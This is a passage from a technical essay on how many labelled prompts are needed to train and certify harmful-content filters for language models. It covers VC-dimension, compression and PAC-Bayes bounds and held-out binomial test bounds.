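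For a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, WL·log₂W is about 8.4 trillion. If the constant factor were 1, the growth-function bound would require about 2.3 × 10^16 prompts. That number does not strictly apply, because language models are transformers, which are not piecewise linear. At each token, a transformer's attention step computes a score for every earlier token by multiplying activations. It then turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Warren's theorem applies to polynomials, so it does not cover these exponentials and divisions.

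Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) partly close this gap in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* by replacing softmax with "hard" attention, in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring position, or averages the positions that tie. Once the ranking of the scores and the state of every ReLU are fixed, the output is again a polynomial in the weights, so the layer-by-layer count still works. For inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order WL·log(TW), and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. Prompt length has little effect on this bound because it appears only inside the logarithm. But their model also leaves out the normalisation steps between layers that real transformers use, and they state that their method does not extend to softmax.

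Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that transformers with softmax attention, including its normalisation, have a finite VC dimension that grows at most in proportion to the fourth power of the input length. Attention needs one exponential for each pair of positions, so the number of exponentials grows with the square of the length, and the theorem that limits the number of labelings depends on the square of that number. Doubling the maximum prompt length therefore multiplies the upper bound on the VC dimension by 16. The VC dimension may grow much more slowly, since their lower bound grows only in proportion to length.

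Because the limit is finite, some sample size is enough for a guarantee, but the constant depends on the transformer and is enormous. For a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers of 32 attention heads and prompts of 1,000 tokens, counting the exponentials in the proof gives a limit above 10^37. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) derives another bound from the number of parameters and operations, including exponentials, and acknowledges that it should be tighter.

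Counting stored weights avoids all of this because it requires no information about the architecture. Eight billion weights of 16 bits make 128 billion bits, so ln|H| is 8.87 × 10^10 and n is 8.87 trillion. This is more than a thousand labelled prompts for every person alive, but about 2,600 times smaller than the figure from WL·log₂W. The figures differ because WL·log₂W allows over 1,000 shattered prompts per real-valued weight, whereas a 16-bit weight has only 16 bits in which to store labels.

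Teams often fine-tune with a low-rank adapter instead. This method freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 adjustable weights instead of 16.8 million. An adapter with 10 million 16-bit weights requires 11.1 billion prompts. The larger guard adapter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) has rank 16 and covers every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Given that model's dimensions, the adapter has about 42 million weights, which require 46.5 billion prompts.

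### A written policy for a frozen model

The team could instead freeze every weight and use the labelled prompts only to choose the policy text given to the language model. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, count the possible classifiers when people steer an image classifier with a text description of each category. A vocabulary of |V| tokens gives |V|^L texts of L tokens, and with the weights frozen, each text defines one classifier.

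For a 500-token policy and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ln|H| = 500 × ln(128,000) = 500 × 11.76 = 5,880, so the filter needs n = 588,289 labelled prompts. Fine-tuning the same 8-billion-weight model needed 8.87 trillion, about 15 million times as many.

The labelled prompts can affect only the policy text, so the size of the class depends on how many texts are possible. Specifying a 500-token policy takes about 8,500 bits, as many as 530 16-bit weights. The model's other abilities, such as recognising a euphemism or translating from Finnish, may depend on billions of weights, but these don't increase the size of the class because they are the same for every policy the team might write. Each additional policy token raises the number of labelled prompts needed by 1,176, slightly more than an additional 16-bit weight would.

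The guarantee holds however the team finds its policy, whether people rewrite it by hand or a program tries thousands of versions, as long as the chosen policy makes no training errors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study the related problem of choosing a prompt by its likelihood score on a set of examples. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of examples, both roughly proportional to the length of the prompt, so the linear growth isn't just an artefact of crude counting. They also prove that prompts of reasonable length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. A policy class is small partly because there is much it can't do, and it may contain no filter that fits the labels.

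The count is valid only if the model was frozen before anyone used the labelled prompts. If a developer trained the weights on those prompts, the class must include every model that other prompts could have produced. A team can reuse training prompts without knowing it. *YuFeng-XGuard* accepts written policies at run time, and its developers trained it on data from many public safety benchmarks, including BeaverTails. A team that chose its policy for this model using the same BeaverTails prompts could not rely on the 588,289 figure. Prompts collected after the model's release avoid the problem. Trying ten frozen models and keeping the best is also fine, but it requires 230 more prompts.

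The table gives the realizable figures for ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

| Filter | Measure of the class | Labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, at most 20 of 1,000 words | about 3.5 × 10^41 filters | 9,865 |
| Keyword list, any subset of 1,000 words | 2^1,000 filters | 69,615 |
| 500-token policy, frozen model | 128,000^500 filters | 588,289 |
| Linear probe, 4,096 activations, 16-bit | 2^65,552 filters | 4.54 million |
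| Linear probe, 4,096 activations, real weights | d = 4,097 | 11.4 million |
| All-layer probe, 188,416 features, 16-bit | 2^3,014,672 filters | 209 million |
| All-layer probe, 188,416 features, real weights | d = 188,417 | 523 million |
| Adapter, 10 million 16-bit weights | 160 million bits | 11.1 billion |
| Fine-tuned model, 8 billion 16-bit weights | 128 billion bits | 8.87 trillion |

### Filters that make training errors

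A probe that classifies 4.54 million real prompts without one mistake is hard to imagine, if only because some of the labels will be wrong. In the agnostic setting the team can use Vapnik and Chervonenkis's uniform-convergence bound, which rearranges to

n ≥ (8/ε²) × (d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))

If the permitted gap between training error and true error, ε, is 5%, the bound for the 4,096-activation probe is 3,200 × (4,097 × 12.27 + 4.4), or 161 million prompts. At ε = 1%, it is 5.16 billion.

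Counting 16-bit weights again gives much smaller figures. Akinwande and colleagues quote a finite-class bound on how far the true error can exceed the training error, which requires n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²). For the probe, this gives 9.1 million prompts at ε = 5% and 227 million at ε = 1%. This agnostic bound requires 1/(2ε) times as many prompts as the realizable bound for the same class, or 10 times as many at 5% and 50 times as many at 1%. The 500-token policy needs 1.18 million prompts at 5% and 29.4 million at 1%.

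Blumer and colleagues' intermediate bound applies when the training error is small but not zero. With 75 million prompts, it guarantees that every probe with real-valued weights and a training error of at most 0.5% has a true error of at most 1%.

### The size of published training sets

Developers train filters on far fewer examples than these. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes over 1.19 million training samples for fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights. About 490,000 of them (41.2%) are prompts, and the rest are model responses. *YuFeng-XGuard*, which also has an 8-billion-weight version, was trained on 2.8 million samples, but its developers formatted each item with several instruction templates, so the number of distinct texts is smaller. For an 8-billion-weight model, the calculated requirement is over 3 million times the larger set.

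Other training sets are smaller still. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), an adapter on a model with 0.6 billion weights, reports 35,013 unsafe training examples in 14 categories of harm, as part of a larger corpus. *PSRT* (2025) used 40,000 examples in its main experiments. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) used 2,440 prompts collected from GPT-4o, half labelled to be answered and half to be refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't give the total size of its training data, only that its probe used about a quarter of it.

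The finite-class bound also works in reverse. A set of n prompts covers any class with ln|H| ≤ εn − ln(1/δ), which shows how much choice a given dataset can pay for. At ε = 1% and δ = 5%:

- 2,440 prompts cover a keyword list with 30 candidate words.
- 1.19 million cover about 1,070 weights of 16 bits, or a policy of about 1,010 tokens for a frozen model.
- 2.8 million cover about 2,520 weights, which is still fewer than a linear probe on 4,096 activations has.

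Outside these limits the guarantee weakens and eventually becomes vacuous, permitting an error rate of 100% or more. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that the number of possible prompts can make the guarantee vacuous for small samples. With 2,440 labelled prompts and a 500-token policy, the realizable bound on the error rate is 241%. For the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model, the bound does not fall below 100% until the sample reaches 89 billion labelled prompts.

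These comparisons make the published sets look better than they are, because they treat every sample as an independent draw with a correct label. The Qwen Team generated many of its prompts from seed examples, paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording ("How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake"), and translated content into 15 further languages. These methods may well help training, but they do not produce independent draws from a service's traffic.

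The accuracy of the labels is a separate limit. Several Qwen models voted on them, reaching an F1 score above 0.9 against human annotation. A score of exactly 0.9 would mean two wrong labels for every nine harmful items correctly marked. A filter that agreed with such labels 99% of the time could still disagree with human annotators much more than 1% of the time. The Qwen Team later refined the labels with further models, citing annotation noise as one reason.

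Measured performance stops improving at sample sizes far below any of the figures calculated for fine-tuned models. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guard models that write out their reasoning on random subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 samples. The average F1 score rose with each increase and, at 5,000, matched the score from the full dataset. *PSRT* compared training sets of 2,500 to 40,000 examples on four public test sets and found no significant gain from the larger ones. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* did not improve when trained on more than about a quarter of the available data. Under the finite-class bound, 5,000 prompts are enough for a keyword list with 67 candidate words.

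## Why the calculated numbers are large and which bounds give smaller ones

The growth-function bound requires 11.4 million labelled prompts for a linear probe on 4,096 activations, yet developers train useful probes on far fewer. The number is large partly because the proof adds up the failure probabilities of filters that mostly fail on the same samples. A better proof can remove this excess. The rest comes from guaranteeing the result for every possible distribution of prompts, including some on which no learner could succeed with a small sample. Reducing the number further requires an additional fact about the filter or the data.

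### The hardest distribution

The probe's class can shatter some set of 4,097 prompts. Suppose one of these makes up 92% of traffic and the other 4,096 share the remaining 8% equally. A team labels 25,600 prompts from this traffic and wants the error to exceed 1% at most one time in twenty. On average, 2,048 of the labelled prompts are rare, so the sample misses at least half of the 4,096 rare prompts, or 4% of traffic. As with a class of infinite VC dimension, any learner can only guess on the missing prompts, so its error, averaged over all possible correct labellings, is at least 2%. Mistakes on rare prompts cannot exceed 8% of traffic, so an average of 2% means that the error exceeds 1% at least one time in seven, which is more often than the team wanted.

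The same argument shows that (d − 1)/(16ε) prompts are too few for a class of VC dimension d. Adjusting the 8% and calculating exactly raises the figure for the probe from 25,600 to about 60,000.

Requiring confidence 1 − δ sets its own minimum on the number of prompts. If two filters in the class disagree only on a kind of prompt that makes up slightly more than ε of traffic, a sample misses that kind with probability close to (1 − ε)^n, and the learner then has to guess which filter is right. At ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this requires about 230 prompts. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989) combined this requirement with the one that depends on d into a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution can't require much fewer prompts.

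The growth-function bound is larger than this by a logarithmic factor, which is 13.9 for the probe. For some classes, that factor is unavoidable if training may return any filter that makes no errors on the training sample. Hanneke (2016), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it with a different learner, which trains many filters on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. Larsen (2023) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that random resamples of the data can replace the overlapping parts. The majority vote may not belong to the class, so a team using this method would deploy several probes instead of one. These results establish how the required sample size grows, but their constants are too loose to give a useful estimate of how many prompts to label.

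Real traffic is unlikely to resemble the hard distribution, in which the label of one rare prompt gives no information about the label of any other. In real traffic, a labelled request for a phishing email helps a probe classify the next one. Proving a tighter bound requires expressing this kind of regularity mathematically.

### Margins and Rademacher complexity

One such regularity is a wide gap between harmful and harmless prompts. Rademacher complexity allows a bound to take advantage of it. For a family F of scoring functions and a sample of n prompts,

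R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n)·(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

where each σ is +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss and E averages over the tosses. The coin tosses act as random labels, and R(F) measures how well the best function in the family can match them. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the actual prompts.

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) uses a bound on this quantity for linear functions. If the weight vector has length at most L and every activation vector has length at most r, the bound is Lr/√n. The number of activations doesn't appear in this formula, but it can affect r. When Teo and colleagues assume normally distributed features, typical vectors get longer as features are added, so the bound grows with the square root of the dimension.

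A standard theorem turns this into a limit on errors. Call a prompt's margin the amount by which its score falls on the correct side of the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, every probe in the family satisfies

true error ≤ share of training prompts with margin below ρ + 2Lr/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

If the 4,096-activation probe's activation vectors are all rescaled to length 1, its weight vector has length at most 1, and every training prompt has a margin of at least 0.1, the last two terms together equal 21.2/√n. This falls to 5% at about 180,000 prompts. For the same 5% gap, the agnostic growth-function bound needed 161 million prompts and the bound from counting 16-bit weights needed 9.1 million.

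The reduction depends heavily on the margin ρ. Lowering ρ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the requirement from 180,000 labelled prompts to 4.1 million. The team also has to choose ρ before looking at the data, or add a small penalty to the bound for trying several values.

Norms have been much less useful for deep networks, where the usual bounds multiply the norms of all the layers. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated one of these bounds for an image classifier with a test error of 5.84%, and it limited the error only to 3.8 × 10^21%.

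### Filters that a few prompts determine

The bound for a linear probe can also be smaller if a few training prompts determine the probe completely. This is true of the maximum-margin probe, the one whose smallest margin on the training prompts is as large as possible. At most 4,097 of the training prompts determine it, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged.

Let k be the largest number of prompts needed to determine the filter, and divide the sample into 2k equal blocks. The determining prompts lie in at most k blocks, so some choice of k blocks contains them all. Training on those blocks alone would have produced the same filter, which means that the other n/2 prompts act as a test it has passed without a mistake. A filter with a true error above ε passes such a test with probability at most e^(−εn/2). There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose the blocks, so the union bound gives

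n ≥ (2/ε) × (k·ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) used this kind of argument in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* to eliminate the logarithmic factor without a vote. For k = 4,097, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the resulting bound is 1.14 million prompts, so at least nine-tenths of the original 11.4 million were unnecessary.

A wide margin reduces k. The perceptron, a training method for linear classifiers, goes through the prompts repeatedly and adjusts the weights only when it gets one wrong. If all activation vectors have length at most r and some probe through the origin separates the prompts with margin ρ, the perceptron makes at most (r/ρ)² adjustments. The prompts that cause these adjustments determine the final probe, so k is at most 100 when r = 1 and ρ = 0.1. With k = 100, the formula gives 28,325 prompts.

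| Probe on 4,096 activations, ε = 1%, δ = 5% | Condition on training | Labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-function bound | No training errors | 11.4 million |
| Count of 16-bit weights | No training errors after rounding | 4.54 million |
| Rademacher bound | Every margin at least 0.1 | 4.50 million |
| Maximum-margin probe | No training errors | 1.14 million |
| Perceptron | No final errors, at most 100 prompts cause adjustments | 28,325 |

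The last figure can be below the 60,000 that the hardest distribution requires because it holds only when the condition is met. On that distribution, the perceptron would almost certainly need far more than 100 adjustments, so the condition would fail. The team can check the condition by counting adjustments during training.

### Prior-weighted and PAC-Bayes bounds

The finite-class bound gives every filter an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. Nothing in the union bound requires this. A team can assign each filter h a weight P(h), with weights adding up to at most 1, and allow that filter a failure probability of δ·P(h). This replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the agnostic version:

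true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The team must fix the weights, called a prior, before seeing the data. The prior need not be correct, but a filter given little weight gets a weak guarantee. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that equal weights give the textbook finite-class bound again.

Most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, so a prior that gives readable text higher probability can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed for a written policy. A language model can supply such a prior. If it gives the tokens of the chosen policy a geometric mean probability of one in eight, ln(1/P(h)) is 1,040 instead of 5,880, and the realizable requirement falls from 588,289 prompts to about 104,000.

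PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a filter chosen at random from a distribution Q each time a prompt arrives. The penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over filters drawn from Q. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, Q can spread over all of them and the divergence stays small. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues use, the average true error under Q is at most the average training error plus

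√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

The guarantee covers the average error of the random filters. It doesn't automatically cover a single network placed at the centre of Q.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies a PAC-Bayes bound to hate-speech detection, a task similar to harmful-content filtering. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified online comments as hate speech or not, using a question chosen by an automatic search. The prior came from a language model instructed that the text would be a prompt for detecting hate speech. The search chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and an error bound of 46.8% from 160 examples. A much longer question, chosen for accuracy alone, had a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%. The bounds differ largely because the prior gives far less weight to the longer question.

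A 46.8% limit would not justify deploying anything, and the paper acknowledges that it is too high to be useful. Still, it is below 100% with 160 examples. Because the confidence intervals overlap, the shorter question may not be the more accurate one.

### Bounds for large language models

For a neural network, the usual prior assigns lower probability to filters with longer descriptions. If a fixed coding scheme can store the filter in C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. The penalty therefore depends on file size instead of parameter count, so a network with billions of weights can have a small penalty if a short file can reconstruct it. However, the guarantee applies only to the compressed network.

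Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculated the first bounds for language models that were better than random guessing. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to predict the next token of web documents, treating each document as one independent example. Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights that a short seed can reproduce. It expresses all the training changes through low-rank matrices, generates those matrices from a much shorter list of trainable numbers, and rounds and encodes that list.

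For the model with 124 million parameters, the bound on the next-token error rate was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The method gave bounds better than guessing for models of up to 849 million parameters. But the compressed models performed poorly and often wrote ungrammatical text. The compressed 124-million-parameter model had a validation loss of 10.53 bits per token, while the same architecture trained normally reached 4.35. The normally trained model's bound was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than the 15.62 for random guessing.

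A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), used tokens as data points instead of documents because tokens are far more numerous. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof uses an inequality for martingales, sequences in which each step has an average of zero given everything before it. This approach made it possible to calculate bounds for ordinary LLaMA 2 models, rounded to 2 bits per weight after training, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

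| Model, 2 bits per weight | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 47.50% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 47.85% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 58.26% |

The largest model has the weakest bound because its file is the largest. Storing seven billion weights takes about 14 billion bits, which adds roughly 6 percentage points to the error bound computed over 1.2 trillion tokens. The increase is about 20 percentage points for a model with seventy billion weights.

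These bounds limit the average error if the next tokens were drawn again after the contexts already in the dataset, but they do not cover new contexts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that they also apply only to the rounded models.

No safety team has a trillion labelled prompts. With 1.19 million, the size of Qwen3Guard's training set, a penalty of 5 percentage points allows a file of about 8,600 bits, or one kilobyte. That is far too small for a whole model, but a team that starts from a frozen public model only has to encode the changes made by fine-tuning.

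Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) show in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that changes this small can be useful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large adapter without limiting its size, then used its outputs to train a tiny one, and rounded each of the tiny adapter's numbers to one of five levels. The bound increases with the size of the final adapter, but not with the amount of searching used to find it.

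The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the large adapter's accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the accuracy they achieved, but above that of the model before fine-tuning in every domain. For mathematics, with 456,285 questions, the reported penalty corresponds to an adapter of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 bits. None of the four tasks is harm detection, but the method applies directly to a guard model whose decisions can be checked against human labels.

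Other recent work has reduced what has to be compressed. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by its active features in a learned dictionary instead of by its weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits per token with a calibration size of 200,000, slightly better than the 15.62 of uniform guessing. With a calibration size of 32,000, the bound was 20.11, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

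Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler substitute that has a good bound of its own, without changing the original network. The original's true error is at most the substitute's true error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, which suits a filter because live traffic supplies many unlabelled prompts. Bazinet and colleagues obtained error bounds below 50% for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify product reviews as positive or negative. On images, the tightest bounds came from testing substitutes on data not used to train them.

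### The dispute over uniform convergence

This work follows an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2017). Standard image networks trained on randomly assigned labels fitted those labels perfectly, yet the same networks classified new images well when trained on the real labels. A class that can fit any labelling of the n training images has a growth function of 2^n at that sample size, so a bound based only on the class gives the same value for random and real labels.

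One response to the large numbers is to consider only the filters that the training method returns. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves that even this can fail. Its simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs each have a short part that indicates the correct label and a very long part that is noise. Training adds up the examples, so the weights contain both the signal and the noise from every training input.

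On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the score in the correct direction. The recorded noise contributes almost nothing because it is unrelated to the new input's noise, so the classifier is accurate. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input leaves the signal's contribution at 4 but makes the noise contribute about −32, so the classifier gets every one of these reversed examples wrong.

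The reversed sample is as likely as the original. A uniform-convergence bound can exclude a share δ of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every classifier, and each classifier has its own reversed sample. Some classifier with a true error near zero therefore has an error of 100% on a sample that remains, so even the best uniform-convergence bound is almost vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds, though they do not rule out useful bounds when training explicitly penalises large weights.

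They also found that, for networks trained on handwritten digits in small batches, some published norm bounds increased as the training set grew, even though test error fell.

This is consistent with the theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. That theorem concerns learning under every distribution, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

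Wilson replies that deep learning never required new theory, because prior-weighted and PAC-Bayes bounds already account for these results. He compares a large network to a polynomial of very high degree whose training penalises the higher powers more heavily. The polynomial can fit random noise, but it fits points on a straight line with a straight line. The bounds depend on how simple the trained network is, measured by its compressed file size. Networks fitted to real labels compress well and those fitted to random labels do not, so the bounds are lower for real labels. He cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters.

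Both sides can be right, because they address different questions. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the weights store the noise of the whole training set, so no short file reproduces them exactly. Deleting the noise weights gives a simple classifier with a good bound, but it is a different classifier, so its bound does not explain why the original works. A team that wants a guarantee can avoid the problem by deploying the compressed filter. Wilson's case is therefore stronger as an argument about what theory can certify than as a full explanation of uncompressed networks.

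### Dependence on the training distribution

All of these bounds still assume that future prompts come from the training distribution, so none covers a change in traffic. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail under such a change unless labelled data from the new distribution are available.

The calculation is much simpler if new labelled examples are available that played no part in choosing the model. Zhu and colleagues show that the compression penalty then disappears, leaving only the ordinary sampling error.

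## Certifying a finished filter on held-out prompts

Suppose a team finishes training a filter and then labels a new random sample of harmful prompts. Because these held-out prompts played no part in building the filter, a bound based on them has to cover only the finished filter, rather than every filter that training might have returned. The team therefore doesn't need the growth function, and a keyword list needs the same number of test prompts as a language model with 8 billion weights.

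In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls the resulting guarantee the test-set bound. The bound requires only that the test prompts are drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

### The zero-failure rule

As in the finite-class argument, a filter whose true miss rate is ε or more catches all of n independent harmful prompts with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

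n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε))

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 2.9957/0.01005, or 298.07. So if the filter catches all of 299 harmful prompts, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Certifying a miss rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 prompts, again without a miss.

For the same ε and δ, the growth-function bound required 11.4 million prompts for a linear probe on 4,096 activations. That bound guarantees before training that any probe with no training errors will be accurate. The held-out test certifies a single filter after training. It doesn't guarantee that a filter will pass, and the team can't use it to work out how many training prompts it needs to produce one that can.

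A good filter can still fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a miss.

### When the filter misses some prompts

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of k or fewer misses in n prompts is the binomial sum

C(n,0)·(1−p)^n + C(n,1)·p·(1−p)^(n−1) + … + C(n,k)·p^k·(1−p)^(n−k)

The certified limit is the largest p for which this sum is at least δ. The limit is below the true miss rate only if the filter misses so few held-out prompts that, at the true rate, the probability of missing that few or fewer is below δ.

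With 3 misses in 1,000 harmful prompts, the observed miss rate is 0.3% and the certified upper limit is 0.77%. A team that also wants a lower limit can split δ equally between the two limits. This gives the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is 0.06% to 0.87% here.

A common shortcut takes the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. Here it gives −0.05% to 0.65%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low. With no misses, the interval has zero width, which would wrongly imply that the test had proved the filter perfect. Langford recommends the exact calculation because the binomial distribution does not resemble a bell curve when errors are rare.

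Allowing a few misses requires more prompts but gives a good filter a better chance of passing. All figures below are for 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Prompts for a 1% limit | Prompts for a 0.1% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 16,960 | 77% |

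The team has to choose a row before testing. Suppose it plans for 299 prompts, sees one miss, and extends the test to 473. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### False alarms on harmless traffic

The same table applies to false alarms, with harmless prompts in place of harmful ones. Certifying a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 harmless prompts if none causes a false alarm, or about 17,000 if up to ten do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) lists 33,132 short harmless prompts in its test data, enough to certify that rate with up to 23 false alarms. It also lists 918 short attacks, enough to certify a miss rate below 1% with up to four misses.

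Harmless prompts also take less work to label. A team can run the filter on a random sample of live traffic and label only the prompts it blocks, since a prompt that passes cannot be a false alarm. A few of the passed prompts will be harmful, but if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, treating them all as harmless barely changes the false-alarm rate. The blocked prompts do need labels, because if the team counted every block as a false alarm, a perfect filter would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

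This shortcut doesn't work for misses, because they are hidden among the prompts that passed. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding 299 harmful prompts by random sampling means labelling about 299,000 prompts. Collecting or writing attacks takes much less work, but the certificate then covers prompts like those in the collection, which may differ from the attacks in live traffic.

### Choosing the best of many versions

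If the team trains 100 versions of a filter and runs them all on the same harmful prompts, some may catch every prompt by luck. The team therefore has to treat the 100 versions as a finite class and allow each a failure probability of δ/100. This raises the number of prompts needed from 299 to 757, which is ln(2,000)/0.01005 rounded up.

Alternatively, the team can use one set of prompts to choose a version and a second set to certify it. The second set then needs only 299 prompts. Kramár and colleagues split their data this way, picking the best of 100 training runs on validation data and reporting its error on separate test data.

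### Testing again after seeing the results

The figure of 757 is for a team that fixes all 100 versions before testing any of them. More often, a team tests one version and uses the result to build the next. The count must then also include every version the team would have built if the results had been different.

The number of held-out harmful prompts needed depends on how much the team learns from each test. Suppose the team allows itself ten attempts, learns only whether each version missed any harmful prompts, and stops at the first version that missed none. It builds each new version only if all the earlier ones failed, so there are at most ten possible versions, and 528 harmful prompts are enough. If the team instead learns the number of misses each time, the tenth version may depend on nine numbers, each between 0 and n, where n is the number of harmful prompts. There are then roughly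 n^9 possible versions, and the union bound requires about 8,400 prompts.

If developers read the missed prompts themselves, this kind of count gives no useful limit, because they could add each one to a blocklist.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that even indirect use of held-out data can mislead. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

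The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a quantity such as a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout compares its values on the training and held-out sets. If they are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Noise in both the comparison and the returned value limits how much the analyst can learn about any one held-out example. The number of valid answers can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of the queries reveal overfitting.

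In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result, but its answers could be off by up to four percentage points, which is too much for certifying a 1% miss rate. The proven guarantee also requires about 55 million held-out examples for 100 questions, fewer than ten of which reveal overfitting, with a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings in the experiment than the proof needs, and a later paper, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), derives explicit confidence bounds for the method. For a filter with a target miss rate of 1% or less, it takes far fewer labelled prompts to keep a final test set that nobody opens until the filter is finished, and to label a new one after retraining.

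### Errors in the labels

Like the earlier bounds, the binomial calculation assumes that every label is correct. Suppose that 1% of the prompts labelled harmful are really harmless. A perfect filter lets these through and each one counts as a miss, so the filter has only a 5% chance of no recorded misses on 299 prompts. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because a perfect filter's measured miss rate approaches 1%.

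If labellers mark a harmful prompt as harmless, the test doesn't count the filter's failure to catch it. Suppose labellers overlook 5% of harmful prompts, and a filter trained on their labels misses the same ones. Its real miss rate could be almost 6% despite a certified limit of 1%.

Agreement between labellers roughly indicates how common such errors are. In the *Aegis2.0* (2025) safety dataset, each item has at least three labels from a pool of 12 annotators, who agreed about 74% of the time. Suppose this means that any two annotators agree on 74% of items, and that annotators make independent errors at equal rates. Each would then be wrong about 15% of the time, and a majority vote of three about 6% of the time. A perfect filter would therefore have a measured error of about 6%. Real annotators tend to struggle with the same ambiguous prompts, so voting corrects fewer errors than it would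 if their errors were independent.

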